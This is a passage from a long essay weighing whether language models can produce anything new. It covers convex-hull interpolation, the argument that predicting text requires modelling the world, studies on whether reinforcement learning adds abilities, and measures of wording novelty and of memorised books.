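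Zahavy also says that ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, already test abductive reasoning. If so, a model that solves them can do some abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a narrower claim from him, that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, but can't invent a cause for which language has no template yet. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that mathematics might provide its own substitute for sense experience, so a mathematical proof by a model wouldn't refute him.

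### Why the convex hull is the wrong measure

Interpolation has a precise geometric definition. A training example described by a list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction for points inside the hull, and argue that it almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

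A rough calculation shows why. Take N training points and one new point from the same source. On any single measurement, the new point is the highest or lowest of them all with probability 2/(N + 1), and in either case it lies outside the hull. If there are d independent measurements, the chance that it stays within the training range on every one is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{N+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 1,000 training points and 1,000 measurements, a new point has about a 14% chance of staying within the training range on every measurement. A point can be within every range and still fall outside the hull, so the chance of landing in the hull is even lower. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to land in the hull only when there are at least roughly 2<sup>d/2</sup>/d training points, according to a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite. For 100 dimensions,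 that is about 11 trillion points.

They also tested real images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, using the 512 internal numbers that a trained network calculated for each image. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, the share fell to 26%, and with 30, to 1%. Yet networks classify new images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, on this definition, generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases.

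This result rules out the hull as a measure of what networks find hard, but it doesn't refute the critics. A new photo of a cat can lie outside the hull because of a slight, unusual combination of pixels and still look like thousands of training photos. Marcus's experiment shows the problem more clearly. If we treat binary digits as coordinates, every number is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. The new even numbers and the odd numbers were therefore all outside the hull, but the networks could handle some of the even ones. The odd numbers differed in a digit that had never varied during training, which hull membership doesn't capture.

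In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) defends a version of the critics' claim. Hull membership can be a misleading test of interpolation when data follow a curve, because points on an arc between two training points lie off the straight line that joins them. He compressed the 128 internal numbers of small image networks to eight or fewer and found that the networks' accuracy barely changed. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. But distance from the training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, and this pattern was stronger in better networks. He concludes that the better networks represented images in a way that made better use of interpolation, rather than learning to extrapolate further.

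These networks only classified handwritten digits and small photos, and the compression itself may have affected the result. Balestriero and colleagues had used the corners of a cube to show that common compression methods can make points outside the hull appear to be inside. Measuring distance inside the network also risks being circular. A network places "dog" near "cat" because it has learned that the words are used in similar ways, so if we call "the dog ran" near the training material for that reason, we are partly restating that the network can handle it.

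Critics of language models therefore need a measure of nearness that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. They could count the word sequences that a problem shares with the training text, or check whether that text explains how to solve the problem. These measures can give different results. Most large multiplication problems appear nowhere in the training text, but many web pages explain how to do them.

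### What the view predicts

If this view is right, models should do worse when someone changes a rule in a familiar puzzle, even if the change doesn't make the puzzle harder. Their wrong answers should often be right for the original puzzle, much as a network trained on even numbers turns eleven into ten. Training on the changed puzzle should fix that case but help little with a different change. If a model did as well on a wide range of changes that its developers could not have anticipated as on the original puzzle, this would be strong evidence against the view.

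The view predicts that models doing research will do best where the literature already contains the necessary methods, and that they will rarely introduce a new concept. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models had used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems they had solved, though they could also prove difficult statements. This pattern is weak evidence for the view, since a counterexample can require a construction unlike any in the literature. Gowers's observation also predates the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude.

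Marcus has not withdrawn his claim in response to the year's mathematical results. In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind OpenAI's results might be a step towards general intelligence or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside a field where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training. In November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the result was "truly, genuinely amazing", but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little else. He attributed the result largely to Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and Lean's library of over two million lines of mathematics.

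This explanation is about how easily answers can be checked, while his older claim was about distance from the training data. A proof can be easy to check and still be unlike anything in the training text. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also thinks checking is crucial, but he concludes the opposite, that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Reinforcement learning also makes the older claim harder to test, because the model's own successful attempts become training material. A problem far from everything people had written may be close to something the model worked out during training.

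Zahavy's version leads to a riskier prediction. If he is right, a language model that knew only the physics of Einstein's time would not come up with the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, even if it could derive all the idea's consequences.

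## The view that predicting text requires modelling what it describes

On this view, how hard it is to predict text depends on what the text is about. Almost anyone can finish "Twinkle twinkle", but reliably finishing sentences in a patient's records requires knowing some medicine. A program that kept getting better at prediction would therefore have to learn some medicine, along with much else that people write about. People who say that a chatbot "just predicts the next word" usually assume, by contrast, that predicting words is a shallow task.

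### A patient and a physicist

Two examples come from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superhuman AI. In *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a hospital report describes a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day, and continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor only had to copy down a result, but a model training on the report has to estimate from the preceding text how much ammonia was in the patient's blood. In the example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, with the rest spread over other words. The next word is "normal", so the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The penalty for "elevated" would have been 0.36. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make "normal" more likely in such a report.

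A model could arrive at 70% without knowing any medicine, because "ammonia" and "elevated" often occur together. But it couldn't tell patients apart that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that two thirds of such reports are about people with liver failure, whose ammonia is high 95% of the time. The rest are about people in alcohol withdrawal, who can also become confused and shaky after a few days but have high ammonia only 20% of the time. If "elevated" and "normal" are the only options, a model that always gives "elevated" 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that can tell the two groups apart averages 0.30. Training therefore favours a model that picks up what is wrong with the patient from the rest of the report.

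The physicist appears in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page of the supplement. A student asks an experienced professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence and then answers. The transcript contains the answer but not the thinking. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some text records a physicist's new answer to a question and leaves out the reasoning behind it.
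2. To predict such an answer accurately, a model has to predict the reasoning, including how the professor understands the question and applies what he knows.
3. A system that can predict this reasoning can itself reason about new physics questions, at least as well as the professor.
4. So a model that predicts text well enough to get such answers right when they first appear can reason about new physics questions at least that well.

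The second premise is too strong, since a model might reach the professor's answer by a different calculation. The conclusion would still hold, because the model would still be doing physics. It would fail only if a model could get the answers right without doing any physics. A model could sometimes do that by guessing on a yes-or-no question or by adapting a published answer to a similar one, but it is hard to see how it could do so over a long run of varied questions whose answers nobody had published.

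So the argument is strong as a conditional claim, but it doesn't show that any model predicts text this well, or that training would ever produce one that does. The supplement explicitly leaves open whether language models will learn enough to automate science, and claims only that training on human text is no fundamental barrier.

### Lowering the penalty without the physics

Training reduces the average penalty over all tokens, and only a few of them depend on physics. Suppose the professor's answer is 100 tokens long, and 95 of them are ordinary wording that a model could predict from how professors talk. The other five depend on the physics. At first the penalty is 3 on every token. If the model learns how professors talk and cuts the penalty on the ordinary tokens to 2, its average falls to 2.05. If it learns the physics instead and cuts the penalty on the other five to 0.5, its average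 falls only to 2.875.

So a model can improve a great deal without learning any physics. Once it has learned the wording, learning the physics would lower the average by another 0.125, so training still favours learning it. But the model could also use shortcuts to predict those five tokens. It might learn that a professor who pauses before answering is usually about to correct a misconception, and predict "no". That prediction would often be right, but it would fail whenever the student's idea was sound. Millière and Buckner warn about such cases, in which a model gets the right answer from a surface pattern that happens to accompany it.

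In at least one early case, a model learned something about writers by predicting their text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) recounts how Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. He found that it had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, which he hadn't designed it to do. A reviewer's mood affects the wording of the whole review, so detecting it improves many predictions, while an ammonia level may affect only a few words in a long report. We should therefore expect models to learn first about the features of the world that affect text the most. Researchers have since found more detailed world models inside some networks, including maps.

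### Whether human skill is a ceiling

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in March 2023 that a model has to understand the "underlying reality" that produced a text to predict it well enough. The statistics of text, he said, come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had put to him the view that a program trained to predict what people write could at best become as good as people. Sutskever disagreed because he thought a model that had worked out what makes people act as they do could also estimate, if a user asked it to, what an imaginary person with far greater insight would do.

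Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. This is plausible when the imaginary person combines abilities that different people already have, such as a chemist's knowledge and a statistician's care. It is less clear how far a model could extrapolate to insight that nobody has, and Sutskever said this would work only to a decent degree. In an interview published in November 2025, he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two remarks are compatible because the earlier one was about what a good enough predictor would have to understand.

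Yudkowsky gave a different reason in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023): predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". To predict what follows "8633", a model has to factor it, which is harder than multiplying. The difference grows with the size of the primes, and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor the products of large ones. Predicting a writer's mistakes is also harder than making them. The same is true of the results section of a scientific paper, because the scientists could look at their measurements, while the model has to predict them.

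From this he concluded that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters objected to the comparison because human tasks have no upper limit either, and even the cleverest person could do better at most of them. The objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point, which is that the penalty can keep falling after a model passes human ability, so training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. But we can't infer from the difficulty of a task how well a particular system will learn to do it.

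A base model could also have an ability without using it. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows exactly which mistakes a person would make, and makes them when she plays that person. Similarly, a base model that could diagnose the hospital patient correctly might still continue a worried person's forum post with a bad guess, because such posts usually continue with one. Someone who wanted the correct diagnosis would have to find a better prompt or train the model further.

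### What training rewards and what a trained system does

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in The Argument, Kelsey Piper argued that later training makes chatbots more than next-token predictors. Some readers replied that this training only adds layers to a machine that still basically predicts tokens. They commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy by treating the training objective as a full account of the system.

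This is a mistake even about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Training a model to give the next token a high probability doesn't specify how it should do so. The word-pair table and the neural network trained on nine words about cats and dogs had the same objective, but only the network could handle "the dog ran". Some abilities, such as translating between languages, may arise as by-products of prediction without anyone training for them. Millière and Buckner conclude that knowing how developers trained a model often isn't enough to settle what it can do, so we have to study the trained model.

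In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers Piper's readers with a comparison to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring people who survived and had children, yet someone working on a sum is thinking about numbers, not about having children. Alexander adds that the brain may itself learn by prediction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child might learn to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". He concludes that people are "just" predictors of sensations in the same sense that AIs are "just" next-token predictors.

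A critic can accept all of this about evolution and still say that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. We already know that people can reason, so learning that evolution or prediction produced their brains doesn't make us doubt it. We don't already know this about language models. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", which is what the critic denies. The two kinds of prediction also differ, because a child can drop a cup to see what happens, while a model in pretraining can't affect the text it receives. Alexander allows that such differences might matter.

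The evolution comparison shows that "the system can't think" doesn't follow from "training rewarded only prediction". Anyone who claims that a particular system does think still needs evidence about that system.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning seems to offer another way past the limits of human text. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and it passed the best human players within three days. Reinforcement learning also raises language models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

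Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a 1% chance of solving the problem in one attempt but a 92% chance of solving it in 256. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should stay ahead of the original even when both get many attempts. An invented test with two problems shows how it could fall behind:

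| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In mathematics, programming and questions about images, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

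A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on problems they rarely got right. For 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the original model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend what the models could solve.

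Pass@k measures what a model can occasionally do, which may not help users much. One right answer among 256 different ones is of little use to someone who can't check them.

Newer studies mostly agree with Yue and colleagues about commonly used training methods. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The trained models improved partly by finishing answers before running out of tokens, and partly by being right more often on problems that the earlier versions could already solve. Solving problems that the earlier version had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. On physics problems that the trained model got right more often, Yang identified 26 decisive steps in its solutions. All 26 also appeared in the earlier version's attempts, though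 it often failed to carry them through. The earlier versions had already learned from examples to reason step by step, so they weren't pure text predictors.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started with a base model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the full gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but a small share of tokens can matter a great deal, much as a chess player would improve if a grandmaster chose one move in 25. The experiment traces most of the gain to those few tokens,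 but it doesn't settle whether choosing them counts as a new ability.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from longer or more carefully staged training. Supporters of prolonged training point to ProRL, which its developers reported could extend a model's abilities on puzzles where the original did poorly. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics and found that its whole gain at its training length came from finishing more answers in time. That doesn't refute the claim about puzzles, which are a different kind of task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found some extension on AIME problems. With 4,096 attempts at each problem, a model trained by a new method solved three that neither its base model nor a conventionally trained version solved. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the other two models had as many attempts.

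Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles in it, so neither the language nor the puzzles could have been in the training text. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps of this second stage, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved nearly all of them. In other tests, the models handled harder versions of tasks they had trained on, but did poorly when a task needed a different kind of solution.

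Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't improve pass@128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on even longer ones. On this account, reinforcement learning adds little new ability on standard mathematics tests because pretraining already covers that material well, and it helps most on problems just beyond what the model can do reliably. *Select and Improve* (2026) is consistent with this, since its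 models learned to chain more sub-problems together only if they had already seen short chains.

This makes it less important that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. The model changes during training, so a partial success that is rare at the start can become common and make a fuller success possible. Sun and colleagues' model never produced a complete solution in 12,800 attempts, but it could pass some of the test cases, which was enough for training to start. It is harder to say how far this process can go in the largest models, because most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on a leading laboratory's model unless the laboratory gives them the version from before reinforcement learning.

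## The view that novelty depends on what it is measured against

The claim that language models can't produce anything new can mean several things. It may be about new wording, meaning a sequence of words that isn't in the training text. It may be about what is new to the field, meaning a fact, result or idea that nobody in it had before. Or it may be about what is new to the model, meaning that the training text contains neither the content nor examples of the procedure that produces it. On this view, people on both sides often give evidence about one kind of novelty and draw conclusions about another.

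A limerick about a user's goldfish is new wording, but the training text contains many limericks, and this one adds nothing to any subject. The answer "no" would be new to mathematics if it correctly answered an open question, even though the word is common in English text.

### Ideas new to a mind and ideas new to history

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction for people in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who notices that 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are all squares has an idea that is new to her, though mathematicians have known it for more than two thousand years. Boden thought that explanations of creativity should start with the psychological kind, because every historically creative idea was also new to the mind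 that first had it.

For a language model, it helps to ask whether the procedure is new as well as the idea. If a user types in a fact that nobody knew last month, the model can repeat it using only what its training text showed it how to do. Boden similarly distinguished ideas that merely happen to be new from ideas that a thinker's existing rules could not have produced. Most new sentences are of the first kind, since the grammar already allowed them.

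If we ask separately whether a task is new to the subject and whether it is new to the model, we get four combinations:

| | Familiar to the model | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the subject** | Adding prices in an invented shop | Arithmetic in base nine |
| **New to the subject** | A report on a virus found last week | A proof by a method with no precedent |

Suppose a lamp in the invented shop costs 27 crowns and a kettle costs 35, for a total of 62. Perhaps no web page has ever listed these goods at these prices, but the training text is full of two-digit sums. In base nine, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right, 27 + 35 is 63. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1, and then two plus three plus the carried 1 is 6. A mathematician would learn nothing from this sum, but people rarely write out sums in base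 nine, and a model that had only learned what usually follows "27 + 35" would answer 62.

The report on the virus is the opposite case. Doctors may learn a lot from it, but the facts come from laboratory results and case counts, which the model gets from its user or a web search. The model puts these facts into a form that health agencies have used in thousands of earlier reports. The method used in the proof appears in neither the literature nor the training text. This combination is the hardest to establish, because someone has to know both what mathematicians had already tried and what the training text contained.

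So some impressive feats are weaker evidence than they seem that models do more than mimic text. A model might write a sound contract under a law passed last month, or do a routine calculation for a newly made compound. The text would be new, but the model can produce it by following a procedure that its training text demonstrates repeatedly.

The distinction also makes some simple tasks more interesting. A small child can put "cat", "dog" and "ant" in alphabetical order. In the order of letters on an English keyboard, which starts with Q, W and E, they become "ant, dog, cat". The training text contains many alphabetical lists but probably very few in keyboard order, so a critic can't explain a model's success at the second task just by pointing out that sorting words is familiar.

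We can seldom tell by intuition whether something is missing from a training text. Linguists used to assume that a child who says "becomed" or "teached" must have made the word up. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for such mistakes and found the wrong regular form of all 92 basic irregular English verbs (*How much do language models copy from their training data?*, 2021). Base nine also appears on the web, so it is better to call it rare than strictly new.

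A problem can also stop being new to a model during training. The puzzles that Sun and colleagues invented became familiar to their model once reinforcement learning had trained it on its own solutions.

### What the word "pattern" covers

Critics often say that a model only follows patterns. How much this claims depends on how much two texts have to share before we say that they follow the same pattern. Four possible answers, from narrow to broad, are:

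| What the texts share | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | "Suppose there are finitely many primes", copied from a textbook |
| A template with different words in it | "Suppose there are finitely many" followed by some other noun |
| A form of argument | Euclid's proof about primes, adapted to a narrower class of primes |
| The rules of the domain | Any valid proof |

Following a form of argument can take work. To show that no finite list of primes is complete, Euclid multiplied the primes on the list, added 1 and observed that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. A similar plan shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do, but adding 1 no longer works. Instead, we multiply the listed primes together and by 4, then subtract 1. We also have to notice that the result leaves remainder 3, which a product of primes that all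 leave remainder 1 could not do. A model that writes out this proof today has discovered nothing, because textbooks contain it, but the first person to find it made a discovery while also following Euclid's pattern.

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measured how much models rely on templates. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" became article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. They then looked for repeated sequences. When the model OLMo-7B summarized some film reviews, one of its sentences described *The Last Black Man in San Francisco* as poignant and beautifully shot. That text did not occur in the model's training data, but 33 of the 35 repeated part-of-speech sequences in the summaries did.

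Overall, Shaib and colleagues found 76% of the templates in model text in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human text. They searched for OLMo's templates among the 50,000 most common six-word sequences of parts of speech in a large sample of that data. The gap therefore shows mainly that models prefer common constructions. People also use constructions that occur in the training data, but theirs are less often among the most common.

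But when McCoy and colleagues looked at whole sentences, they found that 62% of GPT-2's had a sequence of parts of speech that no sentence in its training text had, compared with 59% of sentences written by people. A model can evidently combine common short frames into sentences whose overall structure is new.

GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified", and it seems to have formed its new words in more than one way. It wrote "LHAWs" after a prompt that contained "LHAW", a string that never appeared in its training text. McCoy and colleagues think GPT-2 formed this plural by a rule, because it had seen no similar uses of "LHAW" to copy. After another prompt, which contained the Spanish word "torero", GPT-2 produced "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros", as if the "tore" in "torero" were the past tense of "tear". English has no rule for adding "-ro" to verbs, so this looks like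 an analogy with a similar word. Marcus and Pinker had assigned rules and similarity to separate mechanisms in people, but GPT-2's coinages suggest that one network can do something like both.

The claim that a language model only follows patterns is false if "pattern" means an exact phrase. If patterns include the rules of a domain, the claim is true but doesn't limit what the model can do, since mathematicians also follow the rules of logic and chess champions the rules of chess. The claim is worth testing when "pattern" means something between these two. A critic might say, for example, that a model can adapt a form of argument it has read but can't find a new one. As with nearness to the training text, the critic has to choose the definition before seeing the results.

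The same choice affects what counts as new to the model. If the familiar procedure is "add, and carry at ten", adding in base nine requires a different one. If it is "add, and carry at whatever the base is", a single textbook page on number bases contains it. We then have to ask whether the model learned the general procedure or only the most common case, carrying at ten.

### How much of the wording is new

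Researchers measure new wording by choosing a model whose training text they can search and checking whether each run of n words in its output appears there. If the training text were "the cat sat, the cat ran, the dog sat", the sentence "the dog ran" would contain no new words, one new pair out of two, and one new run of three. Longer runs are more likely to be new, because any run that contains a new pair is also new. A figure for new wording therefore means little unless we know the run length and how human writing scores on the same test.

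For their RAVEN tests, McCoy and colleagues took three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, gave them the openings of 1,000 passages, and compared their continuations with the real ones. Only 2% to 3% of word pairs in the models' text were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Of three-word runs, 17% to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. But most runs of five words or more were new, and among runs longer than six words, the models' text had a higher share of new ones than the human text.

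Most of the new five-word runs in the model's text must have been familiar pairs of words joined in new ways. A five-word run contains four pairs, so if 3% of pairs are new, at most about 12% of the runs can contain a new pair, yet more than half of the runs were new. The same reasoning applies to the human text, where new pairs could account for at most about 24% of the runs.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared text from Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, with all 334 billion tokens of its training text. The result was the opposite of RAVEN's. The model's text had a higher share of new token pairs than human text (8% against 5%), but a lower share of new ten-token runs (93% against 98%) and new 100-token runs (99% against 100%).

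Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger model and training text may explain the difference. The choice of human text may also matter. McCoy and colleagues used held-out passages from the same source as the training text. When Merrill and colleagues tried this, a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, far more than chance would produce, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training text's cut-off date. If RAVEN's human passages also had near-copies in the training text, the comparison would have made the models look more original than they were.

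The way a program picks tokens makes a larger difference than either comparison with people found. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, so that the program favoured likely tokens more strongly, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%. Larger models also reused more text. The longest match ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human text. Developers can make a model's wording more novel by letting it choose less likely words, but in McCoy and colleagues' tests every such change also lowered an automatic measure of quality.

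Chatbots answering ordinary requests reuse more text than people do, though most of their output isn't in long copied strings. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chatbots of that year prompts such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a large collection of web pages. The median for comparable human text was zero. Explanations and tutorials contained at least three times as much reused text as stories. The human average for film reviews was over 7%, however, because a few reviewers had plagiarised heavily.

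One of their tests resembles the report on the new virus. They asked chatbots for news articles about real events, some from before the end of the models' training data and some from after. The share of reused text was almost twice as high for the earlier events. So models reuse less text when an event is too recent to be in their training data, but they still reuse stock phrases from other news.

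### Scores for originality

Some researchers have tried to combine runs of different lengths into one score. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define a Creativity Index:

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x)=\sum_{L=a}^{b}\text{uniq}(x,L)$$

Here uniq(x, L) is the share of words in text x that don't belong to any run of L or more words found in a reference collection of web text. Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear in that order in the collection, and the sentence has no other match of five or more words. For L = 5 and L = 6, four words are outside the match, so the share is 0.4. For L = 7 there is no match, so the share is 1. The index is the sum over these three lengths, 1.8. A sentence with no match of five or more words would score 3.

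On the index, professional writers and famous speakers scored on average 66.2% higher than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The gap was 31.1% for poems, 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches. Lu and colleagues suggest that models work like DJs who mix other people's recordings, an idea similar to Bender's "remix". But the index measures unusual wording, which has many causes. *The Hunger Games* scores 35.4% higher than *Twilight*. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that some classics may score well because their older English is harder to match with modern web pages.

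The reference collection also affects the result. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered models' scores by 30.1% on average. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they compared the output of one model, OLMo-7B, with its own training data. After post-training, the share of five-token runs that were new rose from 41% to 71% in its lines of poetry, with smaller increases in stories and practical problem-solving. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues think the results differ because Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection rather than each model's own training data. Both findings could be true, because a model may move away from its own training text and towards phrases that are common elsewhere on the web.

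Padmakumar and colleagues also wanted to stop nonsense from scoring well, so they used the harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q), of originality o (the share of new runs) and a quality rating q between 0 and 1. A perfect copy (o = 0) and complete nonsense (q = 0) both score zero. On this measure, models without post-training scored below human text on average. The post-trained OLMo beat the human reference lines in poetry but fell well short of them on problems that require an unusual use of household objects.

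Exact matching misses paraphrases. If a model changes "The patient recovered quickly" to "The sick man soon got better", almost every word is different, but the meaning isn't new. When Lu and colleagues counted close paraphrases as matches, the writers' lead over the models roughly doubled for novels, to 102.5%.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared passages by meaning. A separate neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a passage counts as more novel the further its list is from the list for the nearest training passage. They tested models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and found that these drew on their training data over longer stretches than word matching had suggested. However, when the models were given 1,000 tokens of a human document to continue, one family's text was about as novel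 as human writing and the other's was slightly less novel. Training on instructions made the models' text more novel, as Padmakumar and colleagues also found.

Comparing texts by meaning still doesn't compare the procedures used to produce them. A correct explanation of why the sky is blue has to be close in meaning to many pages in the training data, whether the model copied it or worked it out. A page about sums in base nine will probably look much like a page about sums in base ten, even though the procedure for doing them is different.

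### Passages that models have stored

A model's text can be novel on average and still include long copied passages. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training text. They suspect that this happens because some text is repeated in the training data. Wikipedia, for instance, has 159 formulaic articles about different years of the Boat Race, and one run of 100 words that all three small models copied appeared 56 times in their training text. Many of the long runs that Pythia-12B reproduced were also standard text, such as a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in its training data.

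Books are a harder test, because a novel contains little that its author had to write in just that way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

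Cooper and colleagues repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. The probability of an exact continuation shrinks quickly with length. Even a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability of an exact continuation was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model that merely writes good English would almost never reach that for a page of a novel it hadn't stored.

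Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel when given just the first few words of the first chapter.

This is compatible with the finding that models can store only a small fraction of their training text. If Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, that model could store about 250 billion bits. A novel of 500,000 characters takes up about a million bits when compressed to two bits per character, so the model could hold about 250,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. That leaves plenty of room for famous books, even though the model could not memorise the whole web.

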